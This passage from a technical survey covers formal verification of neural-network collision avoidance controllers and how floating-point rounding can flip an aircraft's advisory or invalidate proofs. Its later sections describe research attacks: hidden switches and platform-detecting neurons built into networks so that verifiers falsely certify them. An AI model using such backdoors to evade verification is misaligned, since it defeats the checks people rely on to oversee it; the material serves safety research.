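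VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are open-source collision avoidance systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS gives advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS gives advisories to turn. Both choose the action with the highest score. The time to loss of separation, $\tau$, is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation in VerticalCAS, or vertical separation in HorizontalCAS. Once $\tau$ reaches zero, VerticalCAS must therefore keep the aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically, and HorizontalCAS must keep them at least 500 feet apart horizontally.

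| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9 | 5 |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Proved separation, nominal flight model | 390 feet at $\tau = 0$ | 1,046 feet |
| Reachable set stops changing | 29 seconds after $\tau = 0$ | 115 seconds after $\tau = 0$ |

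Once the reachable set stops changing, the same cells recur at every later step, so the proof covers all future time. This matters because two aircraft may fly alongside each other for a long time after $\tau$ reaches zero. (The 20-second analysis of Clavière and colleagues instead ends when the intruder leaves sensor range.)

The proofs depend on tight limits on how the aircraft move. For VerticalCAS, the intruder flies level and the ownship accelerates at 12.2 or 13.4 feet per second squared when it follows an advisory other than "clear of conflict". The proof still succeeded when these values could vary by 5 feet per second squared, though the smallest separation at $\tau = 0$ fell to 101 feet. When they could vary by 6, the proof failed, with a computed separation of 12 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer note that over-approximation may have caused the failure.

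HorizontalCAS was less robust. The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and in the nominal model the intruder flies straight. Allowing even slightly different turn rates made the proof fail. The researchers then reduced the penalty for alerts in the table used to train the networks. The retrained networks passed with turn rates that varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. Early tests with equal speeds also failed, because the over-approximation let the intruder gradually get closer than it really could.

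The choice of coordinates also affected the error. Bounds on the aircraft's motion were loose when the state consisted of a distance and an angle, so Julian and Kochenderfer made the motion easier to analyse by training the HorizontalCAS networks on Cartesian positions instead.

### Delay, sensor error and the time between checks

Pilots take time to react, so Julian and Kochenderfer model a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds. The analysis must therefore store the recent advisories along with each cell, and with nine advisories a cell can have up to 729 such histories.

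With this delay, near mid-air collisions became reachable in VerticalCAS. For example, the system may advise a descent when the intruder is slightly above the ownship. If the pilot instead follows an older advisory and climbs past the intruder, the system reverses its advice to a climb. The pilot may then follow the outdated instruction to descend, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft are too close. This model is pessimistic because it lets the pilot switch among old advisories in the worst possible order. The researchers could again prove that these collisions were unreachable after they prevented the system from reversing its advice more than once.

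To account for sensor error, the researchers widened each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder before computing its possible actions. The computation took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, both strong turns were possible whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis allowed the aircraft to alternate between them until it collided. Unlike a spurious action, this alternation might happen in a real aircraft if the measurement error changed from one second to the next. The researchers suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones.

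Clavière and colleagues object that the method checks the aircraft's separation only at discrete instants. The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the margin. The two aircraft in HorizontalCAS approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so between checks they can come at most about 193 feet closer than the smallest separation found at the checks. The proved separation of 1,046 feet therefore still leaves more than 850 feet. The VerticalCAS result with a separation of 101 feet is only 1 foot above the 100-foot limit. At the highest acceleration in that test, 18.4 feet per second squared, the aircraft can come up to 2.3 feet closer between checks, which is enough to cross the limit.

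### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis treats an extremely unlikely collision in the same way as a likely one. This is a serious limitation when pilots and intruders behave unpredictably, since some unlucky sequence of accelerations will often lead to a collision. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead compute an upper bound on the probability. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.)

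They again divide the state space into cells and find the set $A_c$ of possible actions for each cell $c$. An action has a finite number of outcomes, such as different accelerations of the two aircraft, and outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$. If $C_i$ is the set of cells that the aircraft may reach under that action and outcome, the bound for cell $c$ is

$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} \Pr(c').$$

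Cells that overlap the collision region have probability 1, and the method repeats the calculation until the values settle. Suppose an action has one outcome with probability 0.7, which leads to cells with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05, and another with probability 0.3, which leads to cells with bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. The action's bound is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.095$. If another possible action has a bound of 0.04, the cell still gets 0.095, the larger of the two bounds.

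Both maximums can make the bound too high. The outer one applies the worst possible action to the whole cell, even if the controller chooses that action only in a small part of it. The inner one treats every state in the cell as if it moved to the worst reachable cell.

To reduce the error from ambiguous actions, the method starts with one large cell and splits any cell in which several actions are possible, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier, it runs the network at the cell's corners. If the actions differ, the cell is ambiguous, and the method splits it without calling the verifier, only along the dimensions in which the action changes. If the actions are the same, the verifier still has to check the interior. For the full VerticalCAS model, this took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

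During the probability calculation, the method can also split cells whose possible successors have very different bounds. Katz, Julian and colleagues measured the effect on a simplified problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound among all cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The method splits a cell when its successors' bounds differ by more than the threshold.

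| Splitting | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At action boundaries only | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also by successors, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Also by successors, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also by successors, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Further splits where actions' bounds differ | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

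Splitting at action boundaries alone gave a useless bound of 1. Most of the improvement came from more accurate transitions between cells. Further work on the ambiguous actions added little, perhaps partly because the first round of splitting had already removed much of the ambiguity.

The computation for the full model took about ten days on nine cores and gave a highest bound of 0.0605. In the worst starting state, both aircraft are descending rapidly and the intruder is about 660 feet below the ownship. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. In the slices the researchers compared, simulated probabilities were lower than the bounds but showed a similar pattern.

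These numbers apply to an encounter that has already begun, so they are not accident rates. They are calculated for a pilot who follows the previous advisory and, after any advisory other than "clear of conflict", accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. They also cover only the sampled instants. Whether a system meets an aviation requirement such as the one Clavière and colleagues cite, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, would also depend on how often encounters occur. The analysis also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy.

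### The VCAS benchmark

VerticalCAS is also the only benchmark with discrete actions in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP. Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 version, in which the intruder flies level and each of the nine networks has three inputs: relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time to loss of horizontal separation. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

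The pilot's response can also branch in this benchmark. Under "clear of conflict", the pilot accelerates at $-g/8$, 0 or $g/8$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a continuous range. A tool can follow each of the three values exactly, but its proof then does not automatically cover a pilot who accelerates at $g/16$. Enclosing the three values in an interval would cover that pilot, but could cause more false alarms. The 2026 description gives the advised climb rates in feet per second, which is evidently a misprint for feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per second would be faster than sound.

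The set of benchmarks has not changed since 2025, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues compared five tools in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). All except NNV took part again in 2026. The tool immrax assumes continuous control, which fits VerticalCAS poorly because each advisory depends on the one issued a second earlier. Even so, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not list VerticalCAS among the benchmarks on which this assumption led to conflicting results.

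Results for "VCAS" are not always comparable, because several versions exist. The competition uses the smaller networks from Julian and Kochenderfer's first study, while their later study uses networks with 25 neurons in each hidden layer. The probabilistic analysis also uses 25 neurons per hidden layer but adds the intruder's climb rate as a fourth input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also uses four inputs. Its training grid has 4,053,465 points for each of the nine networks, 39 times as many as it would have with a single intruder climb rate. A proof for the competition version, in which the intruder flies level, therefore covers only a small part of the encounters that the four-input versions must handle.

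## How a rounding error changes the action taken

The analyses described so far assume exact arithmetic. The computer that runs the controller rounds nearly every intermediate result, so its scores differ slightly from the exact ones. In most states the difference has no effect on the aircraft, but when two actions have almost equal scores, a change in the seventh decimal place can decide which way the aircraft turns.

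### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two, much like scientific notation. Neighbouring numbers are close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that single precision is the default in the main machine-learning libraries, although specialised hardware often uses formats with 16 or even 8 bits in total.

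If the result of an operation falls between two floating-point numbers, the computer normally rounds it to the nearer one. The relative error is then at most the unit roundoff $u$, which is $2^{-p}$ for a format with $p$ significant bits.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Spacing of numbers near 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11 | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4 |
| Single precision | 24 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0005 |
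| Double precision | 53 | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $9 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues illustrate the limits of single precision with the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. Single precision has no number between $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) and 16,777,218, and the computer rounds $2^{24} + 1$ back to $2^{24}$, so subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

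Programmers often do not control this order. Libraries split long sums among processor threads and combine the partial results in whatever way is fastest. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, note that the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, or even between runs on the same one. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) measures the effect on networks that predict the state of electrical power grids. Repeating a run with unchanged settings reproduced the outputs exactly. Increasing the number of threads from one to six changed the most affected output by an average of at most $2.24 \times 10^{-7}$, though individual changes can be larger.

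### The rounding error of a dot product

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of dot products, in which a neuron multiplies its inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ by weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and adds the products. Write $\mathrm{fl}(\cdot)$ for a computed result. If no number becomes too large or too close to zero for the format, every multiplication and addition satisfies

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

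The computer rounds each product $w_j z_j$ once, and the product then takes part in at most $n - 1$ additions. It therefore picks up at most $n$ factors of the form $(1 + \delta)$, which together change it by a relative amount of at most $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$. Adding the errors of all the products gives

$$|\mathrm{fl}(w \cdot z) - w \cdot z| \;\le\; \gamma_n \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j z_j|.$$

As Murray notes, this bound holds for any order of addition, because each product goes through at most $n - 1$ additions. For small $nu$, $\gamma_n$ is approximately $nu$. A neuron with 50 inputs in single precision has $\gamma_{50} \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$, so if the absolute values of its products add up to 10, the error is at most $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Adding the neuron's constant term causes one more rounding.

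The bound depends on the sizes of the products, not their sum, so it can be large relative to the exact result when large positive and negative products cancel. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) measures this cancellation by the condition number $\sum |w_j z_j| / |w \cdot z|$. If the products' sizes add up to 10 but the exact result is 0.001, the condition number is 10,000 and the relative error can reach 3%. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) notes that the relative error can be arbitrarily large if the exact result is zero. The absolute error still obeys the bound, and this is the error that matters when a controller compares two scores.

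Actual errors are usually far below the worst-case bound because some roundings go up and others down, so they partly cancel. Yao and colleagues ran large networks on four types of graphics processor and set error thresholds from the differences they measured. For transformers, the networks behind language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. The gap is probably smaller for an ACAS Xu network, whose sums have at most 50 products.

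### From one layer to the next

Each layer receives the rounding errors of the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights and adds its own. Murray bounds the total error $D_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ by

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell, \qquad D_0 = 0,$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is approximately the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and $\beta_\ell$ bounds the new rounding error. This is the recursion that describes error growth over control steps, applied to layers. As an illustration, suppose that every layer doubles the incoming error and adds $10^{-6}$. After the seven weighted sums of an ACAS Xu network, the error bound is $127 \times 10^{-6}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$.

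The ReLUs between these sums add no rounding error, because a ReLU outputs either zero or its input, and the format can represent both exactly. But an error that arrives from the weighted sum can switch a ReLU on or off. If the exact input is $-0.000001$ and the computed one is $0.000002$, the neuron outputs $0.000002$ instead of 0. The output error is smaller than the input error of $0.000003$, and in general

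$$|\max(0, a) - \max(0, b)| \le |a - b|.$$

A ReLU never enlarges an absolute error, even when the error switches it on or off. The relative error is infinite if the exact output is 0 and the computed output is not, but El arar and colleagues call this largely an artefact of measuring errors relatively.

The computed scores can also fluctuate when no ReLU switches. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed a single pixel of an image by up to $10^{-6}$ and plotted the effect on a classifier's outputs. The outputs jumped irregularly, although the input to every ReLU kept its sign. Five implementations of the same network each produced a different pattern. Rounding makes the computed scores change in small steps rather than continuously with the state, but these steps are tiny compared with the change in the command when the controller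 selects a different action.

### The margin condition

The final comparison of the scores adds no error, since a computer can compare two floating-point numbers exactly, but earlier rounding errors in the scores can reverse their order. Manino and colleagues give an example with the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which always increases with $x$ in exact arithmetic. In single precision it gives 0.9375 for $x = 15$ but only 0.93749994 for $x = 15.0000029$. Adding 1 takes the second number past 16, where the spacing between floating-point numbers doubles, and rounding makes the denominator slightly too large.

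Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, call a comparison unstable if its result can differ between floating-point and exact arithmetic. They distinguish the rounding error in a calculation from the error of taking the wrong branch of a program, which can be far larger. A controller that selects the action with the lowest score takes a different branch for each action.

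Suppose that every computed score $\hat{y}_i$ differs from the exact score $y_i$ by at most $e$. Let $a$ be the action with the lowest exact score, and let $m$ be its action margin, so that every competitor $j$ satisfies $y_j - y_a \ge m$. In the worst case, rounding lowers the competitor's score by $e$ and raises the score of $a$ by $e$. Therefore

$$\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_a \;\ge\; (y_j - e) - (y_a + e) \;\ge\; m - 2e.$$

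If $m > 2e$, the right-hand side is positive for every competing action, and the deployed network selects the same action as the real-arithmetic network. If $m = 2e$, the computed scores may tie. If $m < 2e$, errors within the bound can reverse the order of the scores, though in many such states the actual errors are too small to do so.

The same condition can be used when only the computed scores are available. If the computed margin exceeds $2e$, the network makes the same choice in real arithmetic. To conclude that a second computer with the same error bound also agrees, the margin on the first must exceed $4e$, because each computer's margin can differ from the exact one by up to $2e$.

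The margin condition is often stricter than necessary, because rounding errors from hidden neurons that two scores share partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, as the relaxation errors discussed earlier do. Murray's bound on the margin accounts for this cancellation. It assumes no cancellation between rounding errors in the last layer, where the computer calculates each score in a separate dot product.

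Titolo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ordinary programs. Their tool replaces each comparison with a stricter one that allows for rounding, and the program stops with a warning if the outcome is uncertain. A collision avoidance system cannot simply stop, so it would need a fallback action for these cases.

### Two orders of addition, two actions

The numbers in this example are invented, but they have magnitudes typical of single precision. Two actions remain in contention, a weak left turn and a strong right turn. The score of the weak left turn is the sum of three terms:

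$$y_{\text{left}} = 16 + 0.0000008 - 15.75 = 0.2500008.$$

The strong right turn has a constant score, $y_{\text{right}} = 0.2500004$. The controller chooses the action with the lowest score, so in exact arithmetic it turns right, with an action margin of $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Order of addition | First result | Score, weak left | Score, strong right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(16 + 0.0000008) - 15.75$ | 16 | 0.25 | 0.2500004 | Weak left |
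| $(16 - 15.75) + 0.0000008$ | 0.25 | 0.2500008 | 0.2500004 | Strong right |

Between 16 and 32, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ apart. The small term is less than half of that, so in the first order, adding it to 16 gives 16. In the second order, the large terms cancel first and leave 0.25. The spacing there is only $3 \times 10^{-8}$, so adding the small term changes the result.

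Both computers round every operation correctly, so neither is faulty. The first order is left to right. The second order could arise if one thread adds the first and third terms while another handles the second term.

Under the margin condition, this state is vulnerable. With two additions, the error is at most about $2u$ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, which is $2 \times 6.0 \times 10^{-8} \times 31.75 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-6}$. A margin above $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ would rule out a flip in either order, but the actual margin is about one-twentieth of that.

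### Errors in the inputs

The controller must also compute the network's inputs from the positions and velocities of the two aircraft, which introduces further rounding. Bak and Tran give the formulas. With $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ as the differences between the aircraft's coordinates, the distance and the angle to the intruder are

$$\rho = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}, \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} - \theta_{\text{own}},$$

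where $\theta_{\text{own}}$ is the ownship's heading. If the coordinate differences are exact, the squares, the sum and the root together cause a relative error of about $2u$ at most. For a distance of 7,000 feet in single precision, that is less than a thousandth of a foot.

Subtracting the coordinates can cause a much larger error, because it removes their large common part but leaves their rounding errors. Suppose the computer stores positions in single precision relative to a point about a million feet (300 km) away. Representable positions there are a sixteenth of a foot apart, so each coordinate may be wrong by up to a thirty-second of a foot and their difference by up to a sixteenth.

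The arctangent depends on the software as well as on the format. Manino and colleagues report that one widely used mathematical library, MUSL, guarantees the nearest representable result for square roots but not for its other functions. Two computers with different libraries can therefore give the network slightly different angles for the same encounter. (An angle near $\pi$ is a special case, because a tiny error can turn it into one near $-\pi$, at the opposite end of the input range.)

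Finally, the controller normalises the inputs. *ReluDiff* (2020) describes the ACAS Xu inputs as scaled to the range from −1 to 1. If −1 to 1 represents distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, the limit of the system's operating range, an error of a sixteenth of a foot becomes about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The scaling also adds rounding error, typically of the order of $u$.

If a score changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of input and the input error is at most $\eta$, the total score error is at most

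$$e = e_{\text{net}} + \Lambda \eta,$$

where $e_{\text{net}}$ bounds the rounding inside the network. With illustrative values of $e_{\text{net}} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, $\Lambda = 5$ and $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, the total is $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The action margin must then exceed $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to rule out a flip, three times as much as for the network's rounding alone.

Sensor errors are usually much larger than rounding errors. The 5% sensor error that Julian and Kochenderfer tested is 350 feet at a distance of 7,000 feet. An analysis that assumes perfect sensors doesn't cover rounding in the inputs or inside the network. An analysis that allows for sensor error can cover input rounding by widening its allowance very slightly, but it must still account separately for rounding inside the network.

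### One flip in flight

Suppose two identical aircraft start from the same state, flying at 700 feet per second, and each runs a different one of the two controller versions in the example. One makes a weak left turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and the other makes a strong right turn at 3 degrees per second. After one second, they are about 27 feet apart and their headings differ by 4.5 degrees.

If both then fly straight, the distance between them grows by

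$$2 \times 700 \times \sin(2.25^\circ) \approx 55 \text{ feet per second}.$$

It passes 500 feet just under ten seconds after the flip. At 20 seconds, after 19 seconds of straight flight, it is $27 + 19 \times 55 \approx 1{,}070$ feet.

The collision radius is 500 feet, so once the copies are more than 1,000 feet apart, an intruder cannot be within that radius of both. If the intruder crosses the path of one copy at this moment, that copy collides while the other misses by about 1,070 feet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* warns that an incorrect advisory may steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

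The size of the rounding error does not appear anywhere in this calculation, because the flip replaces one complete command with another.

The copies can also separate faster. In the next control step, each copy uses the network that corresponds to its own previous advisory, so they may receive different advice again. If both copies hold their turns for five seconds, they end up about 685 feet apart.

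### When a flip is harmless

A flip is possible in few states. In the same illustration, suppose the difference between the two scores changes by 0.0003 per foot of distance to the intruder. The margin is then at most $3 \times 10^{-5}$ only within a tenth of a foot of the action boundary, a band 0.2 feet wide. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 1,300 feet per second get 1,300 feet closer between samples, so a sample falls inside the band in about one of every 6,500 crossings. Even then, the actual errors may be too small to cause a flip.

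The rarity of near-ties lowers the risk of an accident, but it does not make a safety proof valid, because the proof has to cover every state. Near-ties may also be more common than this estimate implies if the controller steers the system towards an action boundary and keeps it there. *Stability and stabilization*, a study of discontinuous controllers, describes how small measurement errors can repeatedly put a system on the wrong side of a switching boundary, making it oscillate. It discusses waiting a minimum time between samples as a remedy. ACAS Xu's one-second control step imposes such a wait, but one second of turning is enough to produce the separation above.

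*DeepSafe* (2017) describes a search of one ACAS Xu network for inputs that received a different advisory from similar inputs around them. Experts on ACAS Xu considered the examples it found to be borderline cases of little importance. However, they were judging single network calls, and their judgement does not establish what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

Theory partly supports this view. In a controller derived from dynamic programming, a small action margin means the two actions have almost the same expected cost. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small margin makes a wrong choice more likely but less harmful. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) places the harm where the margin and the error are similar in size and neither is small. Single-precision errors are normally far smaller than that.

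Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves a bound on the average loss from such mistakes. In its simplest form, the bound assumes that the share of states with a margin below $t$ is proportional to $t^{\alpha}$. An error of size $e$ can change the action only where the margin is at most $2e$, and the loss from each change is at most about $2e$. The average loss is therefore of order $e^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error cuts the average loss to a quarter.

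These results do not guarantee safety. They concern expected cost, so two actions can be almost equally good on average even though one leads to a collision in a particular encounter. They also assume that the scores accurately estimate the costs. A trained network only approximates the original table, so two actions with nearly equal scores may have substantially different true costs.

Feedback can also undo a flip. One second later the two copies are only 27 feet apart, and the controller chooses again. If it steers both towards the same safe path, the flip causes only a brief detour. This requires the networks for the two previous advisories to give compatible advice, which the margin condition for the first decision does not cover.

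In the earlier example of a stationary obstacle, a strong turn in either direction is safe if the aircraft holds it. One flip at the start is therefore harmless, even though the two trajectories end up far apart. Repeated flips could still steer the aircraft into the obstacle. A single flip affects safety when one action leads to a collision and the other does not.

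## Safety proofs that fail on the running network

A network running on a real computer may select an action that a verifier has proved it never selects. This can happen in three ways. Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can make the proof wrong even for a network computed in exact arithmetic. The proof can also be correct for exact arithmetic, but rounding in the deployed network changes the answer. Finally, the deployed network can add its numbers in a different order each time, so that the proof holds in some runs and fails in others. The experiments that demonstrate such failures use classifiers, which choose the class with the highest score much as a controller chooses an action.

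### Errors in the verifier's arithmetic

Many exact verifiers pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. One of them, MIPVerify, encodes a ReLU network and a set of inputs as an optimisation problem with binary variables. It searches for the input with the smallest margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and reports a proof if that margin is positive.

The solver computes in floating point and treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is smaller than a fixed tolerance, so its answer is only approximate. If the true smallest lead is −0.0000002 and the solver's error is 0.000001, it may return 0.0000008, and the verifier then reports a false proof. An error in the other direction produces a counterexample that doesn't exist. Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in MIPVerify's answers, a value they chose by experiment. They also cite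 earlier studies in which Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the error can be large. They designed a small network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the neurons

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \quad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + \sigma A), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(\omega B - \omega + 1),$$

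where $\sigma$ is below −2 and $\omega$ is a huge number such as $10^{17}$. For $x$ up to 0.5, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 1, so $C = \omega - \omega + 1 = 1$. Just above 0.5, $B$ falls slightly below 1, which makes $\omega B - \omega$ hugely negative and $C$ zero. The network assigns one class where $C$ is 1 and the other where $C$ is 0.

Double-precision numbers near $10^{17}$ are 16 apart. If the solver adds 1 to $\omega$ before it subtracts $\omega$, the 1 is lost to rounding, $C$ becomes 0 for every input, and the first class seems never to occur. The running network adds the 1 last and computes $C$ correctly, so in this case the verifier is wrong.

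Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 receives a different class from $x = 0.75$. Such an input exists. They tried 8,500 combinations of $\sigma$ and $\omega$ with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and MIPVerify reported every time that there was none.

They then built the same neurons into a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier adds one to every digit it recognises. MIPVerify reported that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause a wrong classification for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original classifier. The correct figure was 100%, because brightening one pixel is enough to trigger the switch.

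Zombori and colleagues also ran quick tests on four other verifiers.

| Verifier | Small network | Digit classifier with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | could not process it |
| Neurify | false proof for large input ranges | false proofs for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | false proof after a small change to the network | false proofs for 180 of 980 images, the rest undecided |
| RefinePoly | not tested | false proofs for 33 of 980 images, the rest undecided |

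The tools were the public versions, used without tuning. Neurify's result may be due to a programming error, since its bounds included infinite and undefined values.

ReluVal is the verifier most relevant to control loops, because Clavière and colleagues used it for ACAS Xu, and Julian and Kochenderfer used it for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. ReluVal gave the right answer in every setting tested. But its code widens each interval by a fixed constant instead of an amount that depends on the numbers involved, and it doesn't handle the coefficients of its symbolic expressions safely. Zombori and colleagues therefore think someone could probably design a network for which ReluVal produces a false proof.

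### Refuted proofs for trained networks

Jia and Rinard carried out what they describe as the first systematic attempt to refute verification results through floating-point error. Unlike the hidden switch, their main attack leaves the network unchanged. They trained two image classifiers to resist small changes, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs, and searched for inputs that contradict MIPVerify's proofs. The search had three steps:

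1. Take an image for which MIPVerify can prove that the classification withstands small changes. Darken it until the proof only just succeeds, so that darkening it by at most another $10^{-7}$ of the original brightness would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered image, within the permitted range of changes, at which the correct class has almost no lead.
3. Apply random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to parts of that image, keep those that reduce the lead, and repeat up to 1,000 times. If the deployed network assigns another class while the image is still within the permitted range, the proof is false for that network.

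They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and for five implementations of the networks' convolutions (layers that apply the same weights at every position in an image). All five came with the same machine-learning library and used single precision.

| Implementation | Proofs refuted, digits (of 32) | Proofs refuted, photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
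| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. Attempts succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors, and in about a fifth of the cases that used other implementations. In 18 cases, the deployed network already misclassified the image from step 2, so no random search was necessary.

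The search first brought every image as close as it could to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so these counts are not failure rates for ordinary images. They also don't show that the other 238 proofs hold, since many attempts at refutation failed because the verifier ran out of time before locating the weakest image precisely. MIPVerify computes in floating point, so some of the 82 refutations may partly reflect solver error. But rounding in the deployed network clearly contributed, since the five implementations gave such different results for the same images and proofs.

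CROWN, an approximate verifier and forerunner of α,β-CROWN, did better on the same images. It bounds a network by linear functions, and it proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify a nearly tied case, so it produced no proof that the attack could refute.

This protection can fail if an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with a neuron whose largest possible input is exactly zero, so in real arithmetic the neuron is always off and its class scores 0. The other class has a constant score of $10^{-7}$ and should always win. CROWN certified this, but in all five implementations rounding error could push the neuron's output above $10^{-7}$ and change the predicted class. CROWN merges consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always on into a single layer, which is equivalent in real arithmetic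 but has different rounding errors from the running network.

### Why a correct bound can miss the computed output

Zombori and colleagues exploited solver errors that exact arithmetic would have prevented. But Szász and colleagues prove that even a sound bound on a network's real-arithmetic output can fail to contain the output that the deployed network computes.

The sum used earlier, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, shows this. Suppose a verifier computes in single precision and always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

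| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Real arithmetic | 1 |
| Verifier, subtracting $2^{24}$ before adding 1 | [1, 1] |
| Verifier, adding 1 before subtracting $2^{24}$ | [0, 2] |
| Deployed network, subtracting before adding | 1 |
| Deployed network, adding before subtracting | 0 |

Both of the verifier's intervals contain the true value 1, so both are sound for the real-arithmetic network. But if the verifier subtracts first and the deployed network adds first, the proven range is exactly 1 and the computed output is 0. A verifier that uses double precision gets $[1, 1]$ in either order, so its bounds always exclude the computed 0. Intervals with outward rounding are certain to contain the deployed output only if the verifier uses the same precision and the same order of operations as the network.

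An attacker can make the discrepancy between exact and floating-point results as large as they want. Zombori and colleagues give the sum $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$, which equals 2020 but comes out as 0 in double precision when computed from left to right.

A verifier cannot check every order of addition either. Three numbers can be added in three ways, but the 50 numbers in a typical ACAS Xu neuron can be added in about $3 \times 10^{76}$ ways. The error bound for dot products given earlier covers all of them, but it protects a proof only if the verifier adds it to its results.

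### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues used the difference between orders of addition to attack verifiers that are sound for real arithmetic. A neuron that computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$ outputs 1 on some computers and 0 on others. The network's designer can add a switch that changes the network's behaviour when the output is 0. In real arithmetic the output is always 1, so the verifier correctly proves that the changed behaviour never occurs. On a computer where the neuron outputs 0, it occurs for every input that the designer chose.

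One example is a two-class classifier that behaves correctly in real arithmetic and in two deployments but swaps the classes in a third. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on networks built to respond to the order and precision of operations. The attack also works against interval analysis with careful outward rounding, the usual way to guarantee soundness for real arithmetic.

### How constructed networks differ from trained ones

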